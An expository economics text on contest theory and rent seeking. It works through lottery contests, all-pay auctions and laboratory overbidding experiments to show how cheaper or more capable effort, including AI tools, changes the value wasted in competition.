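# When more capable agents waste value by overinvesting in competition

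## What a contest is and how its waste is measured

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every participant pays for its effort, win or lose. Lawsuits, lobbying campaigns, patent races and wars are examples. In the survey *The theory of contests*, Corchón distinguishes trade from contests, in which the parties use lawyers, weapons or bribes to fight over who will own something. Because the losers do not get their money back, a contest can use up much of the prize's value. More capable participants may increase this loss, reduce it or leave it unchanged, and finding out which requires a way to measure it.

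Suppose two consulting firms compete for a contract worth 100 to whichever wins it. Each pays its staff 25 to prepare a proposal, so the winner gains 75 and the loser loses 25. The contract is the prize. Effort is whatever counts towards winning, here the work on the proposal, and spending is what that effort costs the firm. Surplus is the total value available to the people involved, which is 100 before the costs of competing and 50 after. The dissipation ratio is total spending divided by the value of the prize, here 50/100, or 0.5.

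If the client had tossed a coin, each firm would have had the same even chance and spent nothing. If the proposals are of no use to anyone, the 50 spent on them was wasted.

### The origin of the idea

Economists began studying contests because of a puzzle about monopoly. In the 1950s they started to estimate what monopolies cost a country. They counted the sales prevented by higher prices as a loss, but treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from buyers to seller. The resulting estimates were tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two for the United States of 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product, which were hard to reconcile with how strongly economists denounced monopoly.

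Gordon Tullock gave his own answer in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. If a monopoly is worth having, firms will pay to get it. A firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to drive out its rivals would do so, and proper accounts would then show a profit of $1. An observer who looked only at that profit would conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered, even though $99 of resources had gone into obtaining it. Theft wastes resources in the same way. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) explains that the theft itself only moves income from victim to thief, but the thieves have already used up time and equipment in planning it. Three journals rejected Tullock's article, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that its ideas were well known.

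Anne Krueger independently reached much the same theory in 1974 and named it "rent seeking". A rent here is the income from a privilege that open competition would not provide. Her main case in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* was the import licence. Where a government gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build capacity they did not need, even if the total number of licences was fixed. In her formal model, people leave farming to seek licences until the average return from seeking them falls to the farm wage. The value of the rents then measures the labour spent seeking them.

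Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, made the same assumption about competition for monopolies in general. In his example, ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million. Each spends $100,000 trying to get it, so together they spend the whole $1 million. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, sum up these early accounts as saying that rivals spend $1 to capture $1.

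Tullock himself later doubted this, objecting in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) that full dissipation is "not necessarily true" because average and marginal cost can differ. Someone deciding whether to spend another dollar considers what that dollar will add, which can be much less than the average return on the dollars already spent.

### The lottery contest

The standard model for working this out resembles a raffle. Each unit of effort costs 1 and gives the agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) one ticket, and a random draw picks the winner. An agent's chance of winning is therefore its own effort divided by everyone's total effort. Economists call a rule that turns efforts into chances of winning a contest success function. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) sets out a more general version, in which a parameter r governs decisiveness, meaning how strongly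 a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. The raffle, known as the lottery contest, has r = 1.

Take n identical agents who care only about their expected money gain. Let V be the prize, x one agent's effort and Y the combined effort of its rivals. The agent's expected gain is

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of effort costs 1. It raises the chance of winning at the rate Y/(x + Y)², so it brings in V · Y/(x + Y)². That return shrinks as x grows, and the agent should stop where it has fallen to the cost:

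V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Since the agents are identical, look for an equilibrium in which all of them choose the same x. The rivals' effort is then Y = (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the condition gives V(n − 1)x/(n²x²) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V/n².

Multiplying by n gives total spending of (n − 1)V/n, so the dissipation ratio is (n − 1)/n, whatever the size of the prize. Sheremeta (2013) notes in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* that this equilibrium is unique. For a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

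| Agents | Spending by each | Total spending | Dissipation ratio | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.90 | 1 |

The two consulting firms were therefore in equilibrium at 25 each. Both would prefer that each spend 10, since each would then expect to gain 40 instead of 25, but they would need an enforceable agreement to keep spending at that level. If one firm spends 10, the other does best by spending about 21.6, which raises its chance of winning to 68 percent and its expected gain to about 47. The first firm then has reason to respond, and the only equilibrium is for both to spend 25.

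Ten agents each spend less than two would, but their combined spending is higher, at nine tenths of the prize rather than half. This is because a new ticket takes some of its chance of winning from rivals' tickets and some from the tickets its buyer already holds. An agent with half the tickets loses half of a new ticket's chance this way, so it stops buying when total spending is still fairly low. An agent with a tenth of the tickets loses only a tenth, so it keeps buying at higher totals.

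The formula also shows how far Posner's example departs from Nash equilibrium. With ten firms and a $1 million monopoly, each firm would spend $90,000 rather than $100,000 and expect to come out $10,000 ahead. Posner's result holds only if that gain disappears, which can happen under free entry. Suppose that taking part in the contest for 100 costs a fixed fee of 1, for registration or a first draft. Ten agents can then enter and break even, while an eleventh would lose money. Each of the ten pays 1 to enter and 9 to compete, for a total of 100. With a fee of 25, only two agents enter, and they also spend 100 in total. So the early assumption that contestants spend the full value of the prize fairly describes contests that anyone can join at a price, but overstates spending when the set of rivals is fixed.

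### Why rational agents do not spend more than the prize

Even with free entry, total spending stopped at 100. The reason does not depend on the raffle. An agent can guarantee itself a payoff of zero by staying out, so in equilibrium no agent has a negative expected payoff. Exactly one agent gets the prize, so these expected payoffs add up to V minus expected total spending. That sum cannot be negative, so expected total spending cannot exceed V.

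The argument is about expected spending, so total spending in a particular contest can still exceed the prize. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1997) showed this for the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins with certainty. When two equal agents randomise their spending as equilibrium requires, their combined spending exceeds the prize half the time.

It also depends on staying out being free, which may not be the case. Suppose four firms compete for a contract worth 100, and every firm that fails to get it, including one that never bid, loses 60 of existing business. The difference between winning and losing is then 160, and the lottery formula gives total spending of 120. All four firms are behaving rationally, but together they spend more than the contract is worth because they are also trying to avoid a loss.

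Where staying out costs nothing, expected spending above the prize requires an error or a motive other than money. Hillman and Long attribute it to emotion or "irrationality", and in some of the laboratory experiments that Sheremeta reviewed, subjects lost money on average. Some errors reduce spending, however. In the two-agent lottery contest for 100, the most an agent should spend against any rival is 25, so an agent that misjudges its rival but responds sensibly to its mistaken belief spends too little. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) studies agents that overestimate the effect of their own effort. With two agents of equal ability, more overconfidence in either one lowers the effort of both. With more than two agents, it can raise effort above the equilibrium for rational agents, and can even take the total above the prize.

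Overbidding means spending more than the Nash equilibrium predicts, while overinvestment means spending more than would maximise total surplus. The consulting firms do not overbid, but together they overinvest by 50, because any spending on useless proposals is too much. An agent that reasons better may stop overbidding, but better reasoning by itself gives it no reason to spend less than 25, which is already its best choice given what its rivals spend.

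### Waste, transfers and productive effort

So far all spending has counted as waste. In many real contests it does not, because the money may pass to someone else or the effort may produce something useful.

If the consulting firms compete on price, the winner might do the job for 60 less. It keeps 40, the client gains 60, and the surplus is still 100. For the firms, this is much like the proposal contest, because competition takes away most of the profit. But the 60 is a transfer, value that passes from one party to another, so society loses nothing. (The losing bidder pays nothing for its offer, so a pure price war is not a contest in the strict sense.) Posner used this difference to argue for auctioning television licences. Applicants spent heavily on hearings before the regulator, and an auction would replace much of that real cost with a payment to the public.

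However, a transfer can set off a contest of its own. A bribe transfers money from a firm to an official, and if officials collect bribes, their jobs become prizes. Krueger describes people getting degrees and sitting through unemployment in the hope of a government post. Part of the bribes' value is then lost in the competition for those jobs.

Other spending produces something of value, but less than it costs. Posner's example is the American airline industry under regulated minimum fares. Because the airlines couldn't compete on price, they competed on service until their extra profits were gone. Passengers got better service, but it was worth less to them than it cost to provide, since otherwise the airlines would have offered it without the price floor. If extra service costs 30 to provide and is worth 20 to passengers, the waste is 10.

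Research races can be less wasteful than that, because a laboratory that loses a race for a patent may still publish results that others use. This is an external effect, a benefit (or harm) of effort that falls on people outside the contest. Posner accepted the usual case for patents on similar grounds, since a monopoly prize can draw resources into invention where the market would otherwise supply too little of it. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues distinguish "redistributive" from "productive" rent seeking by what happens if nobody takes part. Nothing is lost in a redistributive contest, because the prize exists anyway, but in a productive one the value of the prize is never realized. In their model this loss exactly cancels the saving from lower spending, so the total social loss remains equal to the whole rent even as the parties grow stronger.

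All of these cases fit one benchmark, which compares the total surplus after the contest with the surplus from awarding the same prize without the struggle. In the lottery contest that award costs nothing and leaves each agent's chance at 1/n, so all the spending is waste. More generally,

waste = total spending − useful by-products of the effort − any gain from choosing a better winner.

Transfers cancel out, and harms to outsiders count as negative by-products. If two laboratories each spend 25 on a race for a patent worth 100, and the loser's findings are worth 15 to other researchers, the waste is 35. If those findings are worth 60, the waste is minus 10, and the race was better than awarding the patent without one. Some effort may also be needed to create the prize. If an invention requires at least 20 in research spending, awarding the patent without a race would also require that 20,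 so only spending beyond it can be waste.

The benchmark is difficult to apply outside a model, mostly because the spending is hard to see. Posner pointed out that much of it is by losers, such as those who lobbied without success or sought a bank charter they never got. Krueger adds that few firms specialise in rent seeking; most do it alongside production, with the same staff and budgets. The spending that observers can see is small compared with the rents at stake, which is known as the Tullock paradox. Dickson and colleagues list several theoretical explanations, including risk aversion, rivals who value the prize differently, and members of lobbying groups who leave the effort to others. These would mean that the waste really is small, rather than largely hidden as Posner's point about losers would imply. It is hard to distinguish between these possibilities using field data on visible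 spending, which is why so much of the evidence on dissipation comes from models and laboratory experiments.

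## How greater capability changes spending in a contest

The effect of greater capability on spending depends on how agents become more capable. A new tool may make effort cheaper for everyone or only for its owner. It may also reduce the role of luck, enable new rivals to compete, or make the prize worth more. This section uses the example of the two consulting firms competing for a contract worth 100, which spend 25 each in the lottery contest.

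### Cheaper effort for everyone

Suppose a unit of effort costs c instead of 1, so that an agent exerting effort x spends s = cx. Its chance of winning is x^r divided by the sum of x^r over all agents, where r is decisiveness and r = 1 gives the lottery contest. If every agent has the same c, that chance also equals s^r divided by the sum of s^r, because c cancels. The agents are in effect choosing how much to spend, and c does not affect that choice.

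When n equal agents all spend s, one more unit of spending brings an agent r(n − 1)V/(n²s). Each agent stops where this return equals 1, which gives

total spending = r(n − 1)V/n.

If an AI tool halves the cost of drafting, each firm drafts 50 units instead of 25, so its spending stays at 25. At 25 units, one more would still bring in 1 but cost only 0.5, so both firms keep drafting until the return also falls to 0.5.

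Agents can reach this equilibrium without calculating it. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2024) proves that agents in a Tullock contest (one that uses the formula above) reach the unique equilibrium if they gradually shift towards their best choice, even if their costs differ. The proof covers r up to 1. Agents who jump straight to their best choice at every step may never settle if their costs differ. One of the paper's examples is Bitcoin mining, where a miner's expected reward is proportional to its computation. In this model, when chips do twice as much work per dollar, miners spend the same amount and do twice the computation. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2023) also found that simple learning algorithms came close to equilibrium in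 a wide range of auctions and contests.

The neutrality of cost is less robust than the equilibrium. It requires a tool that lowers the cost of every level of effort in the same proportion. Often the last hours of work are the most expensive, and *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the dissipation ratio for a lottery contest in which effort x costs x^γ:

(1/γ) · (n − 1)/n.

When γ = 2, each unit of effort costs more than the one before, and two agents spend 25 in total. When γ = 1, every unit costs the same, and they spend 50. A tool that makes the hundredth page as easy to write as the first lowers γ from 2 to 1, so it doubles spending even though it makes the work easier.

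Neutrality also depends on how luck affects the outcome. In the lottery contest, a unit of effort adds half as much to an agent's chance of winning once everyone's effort has doubled. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest with many agents in which a random term affects each agent's result and a fixed share of agents win. In that contest, a unit of effort adds the same amount to an agent's chance however much effort everyone is making. If effort e costs A·e², halving A doubles both effort and spending. Spending can rise this way only until it equals what the agents expect to win, since beyond that point each would do better to make no effort.

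Cheaper effort can also reduce total spending. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) uses a formula in which the return to additional effort can fall to zero. In its simplest version, with a prize of 100 and the other two parameters set to 1, cutting the cost of a unit of effort from 50 to 25 lowers the total spending of two agents from 25 to 18.75. The agents increase their effort by only half, because any more would add too little to be worth even the lower cost.

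*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) shows that a limit on the number of attempts has a similar effect when agents search for a good result. Suppose two consulting firms each pay for one design after another, the quality of each design is random, and the firm that submits the better one wins 100. With unlimited attempts, each firm stops at the first design in the top Nc/V of all designs, where N is the number of firms, c the cost of one attempt, and V the prize. At a cost of 20, each firm accepts a design in the top 40 percent and makes 2.5 attempts on average. At a cost of 5, each accepts only a design in the top 10 percent and makes 10 attempts on average. In both cases each firm spends 50 on average, so their combined spending equals the prize.

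If each firm can make at most two attempts and submits the better design, Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equilibrium condition gives total spending of about 59 when an attempt costs 20 and about 18 when it costs 5. The firms keep most of the saving because they cannot make more than two attempts each.

### More decisive contests

An agent that exerts twice its rival's effort wins two times in three at r = 1 and four times in five at r = 2. Greater capability could raise r if judges became better at telling good proposals from bad ones, or if the agents made fewer random errors. A small lead would then be worth more, so each firm would have more reason to seek one. For two equal agents, the formula gives total spending of 25 at r = 0.5, 50 at r = 1 and 100 at r = 2.

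The formula holds only up to r = n/(n − 1), where total spending reaches the value of the prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) collects results showing that beyond this point the agents' expected gain is zero, so their total spending still equals the value of the prize on average. The limit is 2 for two agents, 4/3 for four and 10/9 for ten. Ten agents already spend a total of 90 in the lottery contest, so greater decisiveness can add only 10, whereas it can add 50 for two agents.

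Contests over several things are harder to predict. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, study two agents with unequal costs who compete on several dimensions, such as price, quality and speed. With three dimensions, the paper's results guarantee a single equilibrium without randomisation only up to r = 1/2 if the prizes depend on how many dimensions an agent wins, and only up to r = 1/3 if the prizes may also depend on the agent's identity.

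As r grows without limit, the contest becomes the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins with certainty. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium. If one firm plans to spend 40, the other will spend 41, and they will keep outbidding each other until one prefers to spend nothing. The other then needs to spend hardly anything, which tempts its rival back in. In equilibrium, each firm instead draws its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A firm that spends 30 against such a rival wins the prize of 100 30 percent of the time, so it breaks even on average, as it would with any other amount in that range. Each firm spends 50 on average, so together they spend the whole prize. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows that expected total spending also equals the prize with any larger number of equal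 agents.

In this family of contests, equal agents never spend less when effort becomes more decisive. Sorokin and Matros argue that this is partly due to the formula. They identify a feature they call suppression, in which more effort by the agent investing more makes the other's effort less effective. Under the opposite, empowerment, it makes the other's effort more effective. For instance, extra research by a leading firm limits its rival's options if the patent system is strong, but helps the rival if knowledge leaks easily. Every Tullock contest has suppression, and the all-pay auction is the extreme case.

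Their own formula has a separate parameter for suppression. With one set of values they plot, scaled to a prize of 100, two equal agents spend 25 in total without suppression. As suppression increases, total spending rises to 50 and then falls, reaching 25 when suppression is twice as strong as at the peak. Spending rises at first because a lead becomes harder for the rival to overcome. Past the peak there is no equilibrium in fixed amounts, and the agents randomise around an average that falls as suppression grows. Agents also randomise in the all-pay auction, but equal agents still spend the whole prize there, so whether spending falls depends on the exact shape of the contest.

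### When one agent pulls ahead

So far every agent has had the same costs. In a lottery contest between agents with unit costs c₁ and c₂, each chooses its effort so that the return on the last unit equals its own cost:

V · x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁ and V · x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂.

Multiplying the first equation by x₁ and the second by x₂ gives the same left-hand side, so the two agents spend the same amount of money, however unequal they are. Dividing one equation by the other shows that their efforts stand in the ratio c₂ to c₁. Each therefore spends

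V · c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)².

When a unit of effort costs one agent 1 and the other 4, each spends 16, for a total of 32, compared with 50 when the agents are equal. The stronger agent gets four times as much effort for its money and wins 80 percent of the time. The weaker agent holds back because its chances are poor, and the stronger one then has little need to try harder. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

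Total spending in this contest depends only on the ratio of the two agents' costs. Waste falls as the leader pulls further ahead and rises as the weaker agent catches up. If the leader's advantage grows from fourfold to tenfold, total spending falls from 32 to about 17. If the weaker agent instead halves its cost from 4 to 2, spending rises to about 44, and if it catches up completely, to 50.

Pursuing an advantage can still be wasteful. Suppose both firms start with a unit cost of 1 and can buy a tool for 10 that lowers it to 0.25. If neither buys it, each expects to gain 25. If only one buys it, that firm expects 64 before paying for the tool, and its rival expects 4. If both buy it, each again expects 25 before paying. Each firm does better by buying whatever the other does, so both buy, and each expects 15 after paying. If the price of the tool reflects real resources, the 20 they spend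 on tools is wasted in addition to the 50 they spend in the contest.

The all-pay auction makes the effect of inequality stronger. Suppose that the prize is worth v₁ to one bidder and v₂ to the other, with v₁ at least as large as v₂. The weaker bidder will never bid more than v₂, so the stronger has no reason to do so either. In equilibrium the stronger bidder spreads its bids evenly between 0 and v₂. The weaker bids nothing with probability 1 − v₂/v₁ and otherwise also spreads its bids evenly over that range. Their average bids are v₂/2 and v₂²/(2v₁), so expected total spending is

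v₂(1 + v₂/v₁)/2.

Expected total spending is 100 when both bidders value the prize at 100. It falls to 62.5 when one bidder's value rises to 400, because the weaker bidder then stays out three times in four.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, concluded from this that a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the one who values the prize most. This is known as the exclusion principle. If three bidders value the prize at 400, 100 and 99 and all of them may bid, the third stays out and the other two spend a combined 62.5 in expectation. Without the strongest bidder, expected spending rises to about 98.5 because the remaining two are almost equal.

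If the bids are wasted effort, exclusion hurts the bidders by much more than the rise in spending, because the bidder who valued the prize at 400 can no longer win it. Before the exclusion, that bidder expected to gain 300 and the others nothing. Afterward, the remaining two have a combined expected gain of 1.

The same numbers can describe differences in skill. Baye and colleagues (1996) point out that a bidder's value can stand for the prize divided by that bidder's unit cost of effort. Values of 400, 100 and 99 then correspond to a common prize of 100 and unit costs of 0.25, 1 and about 1.01. The formula now gives total effort, and total spending is the sum of each agent's effort multiplied by its unit cost. Removing the most skilled agent raises total effort from 62.5 to 98.5, as before, but raises spending from 25 to 99.

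Inequality also changes the effect of decisiveness. Two agents with unit costs of 1 and 4 spend about 22 in total at r = 0.5 and 32 at r = 1, but only 25 in the all-pay auction, where luck no longer helps keep the weaker agent in the contest. Better judging can therefore reduce waste when one agent is far ahead, although it raises waste among equals.

Not everyone reacts to a strong rival this way. In *Exclusion in the all-pay auction*, Fehr and Schmid (2017) tested the exclusion principle on groups of three bidders with values of 30, 16 and 15, or 51, 16 and 15. In theory, removing the strongest bidder should raise average total bids from 12.3 to 14.5 in the first case and from 10.5 to 14.5 in the second. In the experiment, total bids were substantially higher with the strongest bidder present. The weaker bidders bid more when that bidder was absent, but not enough to make up the difference.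 Strong bidders often bid 16 or more to be sure of winning, although this usually earned them less than the equilibrium strategy would have. A dominant agent with a strong dislike of losing may therefore waste more than the formula predicts.

*Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) shows that the exclusion principle depends on awarding the prize to the highest bid. If the strongest bidder instead has to beat the others by a set margin, expected spending can be much higher. With values of 400 and 100 and a margin just under 300, it rises from 62.5 to nearly 362.5. The politician would then never want to exclude that bidder. But if the bids are useless effort, this handicap turns almost all of the strongest bidder's gain into waste.

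Some of these results can reverse when agents know things about themselves that their rivals do not. Kirkegaard (2023), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, finds that the exclusion principle can reverse when performance is also partly random. *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (2026) includes an example in which expected spending rises when the weaker of two bidders becomes even weaker. Discouragement is best seen as a tendency, most reliable when agents know how strong their rivals are.

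### Contests with several stages

In a long contest, equal agents can become unequal simply because one of them wins the first round. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the prize's value such contests use up.

Suppose the two consulting firms compete in a best-of-three series, each round is a lottery contest, and the winner of the series gets 100. If they reach a third round, that round is a single contest for the 100, in which each firm spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. In the second round, the firm that won the first gets 100 if it wins again and a third round worth 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake. The other firm gets the third round if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it has 25 at stake. The leader spends about 14 and the other firm about 5, and the leader wins the round three times in four.

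In the first round, each firm therefore has about 66 at stake and spends about 16. Expected spending over the series is 64, more than the 50 spent in a single round. The firms still spend less than two-thirds of the prize because the second round is so uneven.

Deng and colleagues prove that total spending in a best-of series stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, however long the series is. The same is true of a tug-of-war, in which an agent wins by getting a set number of rounds ahead, even if that number is very large. In both contests, early wins keep counting, so one agent can build a lead large enough that the other almost gives up.

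The result changes when leads are easy to lose. If an agent has to win K rounds in a row, a single loss wipes out its lead, and total spending approaches the full prize as K grows. Total spending also approaches the full prize in a tug-of-war that returns to the start at random moments, provided the required lead is large. In general, this happens when each agent is very likely to hold an almost worthless position at some point before the end. For a prize worth 100, if there is at least a 95 percent chance that both agents will at some point hold positions worth no more than 5, total spending is above 80, because both agents, including the one that recovers to win, have spent heavily on positions they then lost.

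The paper applies its theory to a market in which new technology repeatedly reopens the competition. The incumbent has a large advantage in each round, but given enough rounds it will almost certainly lose its place at some point, and spending again approaches the full value of the prize. The paper mentions Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as firms that lost their lead after such a change, but only as illustrations, and it does not measure what their rivals spent. The theory implies that the pace of progress in capability matters less than whether that progress adds to existing leads or cancels them, because everyone keeps spending when leads are repeatedly cancelled.

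### Cheaper entry and larger prizes

A tool may allow agents who previously lacked the skill to compete. If it raises the number of firms that can write a credible proposal from two to ten, total spending in the lottery contest rises from 50 to 90. With the rising costs described earlier (γ = 2), total spending rises from 25 to 45 and cannot exceed 50, however many firms enter.

The effect is less clear when the obstacle was a fee, because lowering a fee reduces waste only until it attracts another firm. Suppose that entering costs 12. Two firms enter, since a third would expect to gain only 11.1 from the contest before paying the fee, and they spend 24 on fees and 50 on effort. If the fee falls to 11, a third firm enters and total spending rises from 74 to almost 100. If the fee had instead fallen from 20 to 12, no third firm would have entered and the two firms would have saved 16 in total.

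That holds only if the fee uses up real resources. If the fee goes to the client, it is a transfer, and a high fee reduces waste by keeping rivals out.

The dissipation ratio in the lottery contest does not depend on the size of the prize, so the two firms together spend 100 if the contract becomes worth 200. In the contest with fixed luck and quadratic costs from *Success functions in large contests*, the ratio rises with the prize, so doubling the prize quadruples spending.

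Whether higher spending on a larger prize leaves people worse off depends on why the prize grew. If the contract in the lottery contest is worth 100 more because the winner can do better work, the surplus left after the firms' spending rises from 50 to 100. If the extra 100 comes from the winner's ability to overcharge its customers, the total value to everyone remains 100. The firms still spend 100 competing for the contract, so the surplus falls from 50 to zero.

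### Benefits and harms to outsiders

In the basic model, cheaper effort left spending at 50 but increased effort, which can affect people outside the contest. Suppose each unit of effort gives outsiders a benefit of 0.2, perhaps because the proposals contain research that others can use. With a unit cost of 1, the two firms produce a total of 50 units and outsiders gain 10. If the cost falls to 0.1, the firms produce 500 units and outsiders gain 100. Spending is still 50, so waste, net of the benefit to outsiders, falls from 40 to minus 50, which means the contest creates more value than it uses up.

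If each unit instead costs outsiders 0.2, for example in time spent reading the proposals, the harm also grows from 10 to 100 and the waste goes from 60 to 150. For total spending S and an external benefit of e per unit of effort,

waste = S(1 − e/c),

where e is negative for a harm. The contest stops being wasteful once a unit of effort costs less than the benefit it gives to others. As c falls, the sign of e comes to matter more than anything that happens between the contestants. The calculation assumes that the five-hundredth unit is as useful or as harmful as the first. Research that repeats earlier research would bring a smaller gain, and a reader who is already overloaded might suffer a larger harm.

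*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a market for content, where there is no contest. Cheaper AI production lowers prices, but it also increases the volume of AI content, which harms others. If that harm is large enough, total welfare falls as production becomes cheaper.

A tool may also change the kind of effort agents make. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models contestants who divide their time between creative and "mechanistic" effort, where AI capability makes mechanistic effort more productive for everyone. If only creative work benefits outsiders, a shift toward mechanistic effort would reduce the public gain even as measured performance improved.

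The benefit of a search contest may be the quality of the winning result. Ozdenoren and Erkurt consider a planner who values that quality and can choose both the prize and the number of contestants. With unlimited attempts, two contestants are best, because each contestant in a larger field accepts a worse result. A larger field can be worthwhile if attempts are limited and rare results are far better than typical ones.

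### The direction of each effect

The table uses a prize of 100 and, unless otherwise noted, a lottery contest between two equal agents with a unit cost of 1. It assumes that effort is useless to outsiders, except in the last two rows.

| Change | Total spending | Effect on waste | What can alter the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort costs half as much for everyone | 50 → 50 | None | Rises if luck has a fixed size; falls if attempts are limited |
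| One agent's cost falls to 0.25 | 50 → 32 | Falls | A leader that overbids to be safe; private information |
| A laggard's cost falls from 4 to 1 | 32 → 50 | Rises | Private information |
| Decisiveness rises from 1 to 2 | 50 → 100 | Rises | Can fall if the agents are very unequal |
| Suppression increases steadily (Sorokin and Matros's formula) | 25 → 50 → 25 | Rises, then falls | The shape of the contest |
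| Strongest bidder leaves an all-pay auction (values 400, 100, 99) | 62.5 → 98.5 | Rises | Overbidding by the strongest; a different rule for choosing the winner |
| Leads become easy to lose in a long contest | Towards 100 | Rises | Early wins that count for good |
| Agents increase from 2 to 10 | 50 → 90 | Rises | Smaller if entrants save on wasteful fees |
| Prize doubles to 200 | 50 → 100 | Rises | Surplus can still grow if the extra value is real |
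| Effort costs a tenth as much, and each unit gives outsiders 0.2 | 50 → 50 | Falls, from 40 to −50 | Diminishing usefulness |
| Effort costs a tenth as much, and each unit costs outsiders 0.2 | 50 → 50 | Rises, from 60 to 150 | Harm that grows faster or slower than effort |

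## Laboratory contests and why people overspend

The results so far mostly assume that agents make their best choice. People often don't, and laboratory experiments can measure how far off they are because the experimenter sets the prize and the rules and records every bid.

The economists Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory lottery contest in 1989. They put subjects in pairs, gave them money to bid with, and offered $8 to the winner of each pair. Both subjects paid their bids, and a random draw weighted by the bids picked the winner. The pairs changed each period, which made it harder for two subjects to cooperate by bidding low. In equilibrium each subject bids a quarter of the prize, or $2. Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, reports an average bid of $2.24, for a dissipation ratio (total bids divided by the prize) of 0.56 instead of 0.5. Subjects therefore overbid by 12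 percent, much less than in most later experiments.

### How much people overspend

Sheremeta's 2013 survey covers 30 studies of lottery contests between equal players. In 28 of them, subjects bid significantly more than the equilibrium bid. The median excess was 72 percent of the equilibrium bid, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent.

The same rate of overbidding wastes more in a larger group. With n players, total equilibrium spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, so total spending reaches the full prize when the overbidding rate is 1/(n − 1). That rate is 100 percent for two players, 33 percent for four and 12.5 percent for nine. At a rate of 72 percent, two players would together spend 86 on a prize of 100, and four would spend 129.

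Lim, Matros and Turocy varied the number of players in an experiment with a prize of 1,000. The ratios in the table are calculated from the average bids Sheremeta lists.

| Players | Predicted bid | Actual bid | Overbidding rate | Predicted dissipation ratio | Actual dissipation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 61% | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 230% | 0.89 | 2.93 |

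Subjects bid nearly the same amount whether they had one rival or eight. The equilibrium bid falls by 60 percent over that range, so the overbidding rate rose with the number of rivals. In the groups of nine, the average subject paid 326 for a one-in-nine chance at 1,000, losing about 215.

Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalysed the survey's data, which consist of 39 averages from the 30 studies. In their main model, each additional player adds about 21 percentage points to the overbidding rate. The rate is about 45 points higher in experiments that ran only once than in those where subjects played repeatedly against changing opponents, which suggests that experience reduces overbidding. They estimate that overbidding rises with the amount subjects have to bid until that amount reaches about 1.4 times the prize, and then falls. They also found less overbidding in countries with more ethnic,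 linguistic and religious diversity, but the data cover only five Western countries and they advise caution. They could not weight the studies by size or precision, so these figures are rough.

Overspending depends on the type of contest. A newer survey by Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) reports it in lottery contests and in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but not consistently in all-pay auctions with two. It is also less common in rank-order tournaments, where the prize goes to the best performance and performance is effort plus luck. Even without overbidding, two equal bidders in an all-pay auction together spend the full value of the prize on average, more than two people spend in a lottery contest at the median rate of overbidding.

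### Mistakes

One possible explanation is that people make errors, but it has to account for why the errors go mostly in one direction. Economists often model this with quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the usual version, the probability of choosing a bid x is proportional to

e^(π(x)/μ),

where π(x) is the expected gain from that bid, given that everyone else is choosing in the same noisy way, and μ is the amount of noise. With almost no noise, behaviour approaches the Nash equilibrium. With unlimited noise, every possible bid is equally likely.

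If the prize is 100 and a rival bids 25, a bid of 25 brings an expected gain of 25, a bid of 50 brings an expected gain of 16.7, and a bid of 100 brings an expected loss of 20. Under the formula, with μ equal to 10, a person chooses 25 about 2.3 times as often as 50 and about 90 times as often as 100. Errors push the average bid up because there is more room above the equilibrium than below it. Someone who picked at random between 0 and 100 would bid 50 on average, which is twice the equilibrium for two players and about five times the equilibrium for nine. Errors can therefore explain why overbidding increases with the number of players.

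It also implies that people should overbid less when they have less money to bid with, even if they still have more than they need. In an experiment that Sheremeta describes, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, and the predicted bid was 22.5. Some subjects could bid up to 60 and others up to 40. Random bids would average 30 and 20, and the actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0. The lower limit turned overbidding into slight underbidding and cut the dissipation ratio from 0.98 to 0.70.

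This is good evidence that error causes overspending, since a limit of 40 would not stop someone who loves winning from bidding 29. But it isn't conclusive, because the subjects who could bid more also had more money, and richer people may care less about spending it.

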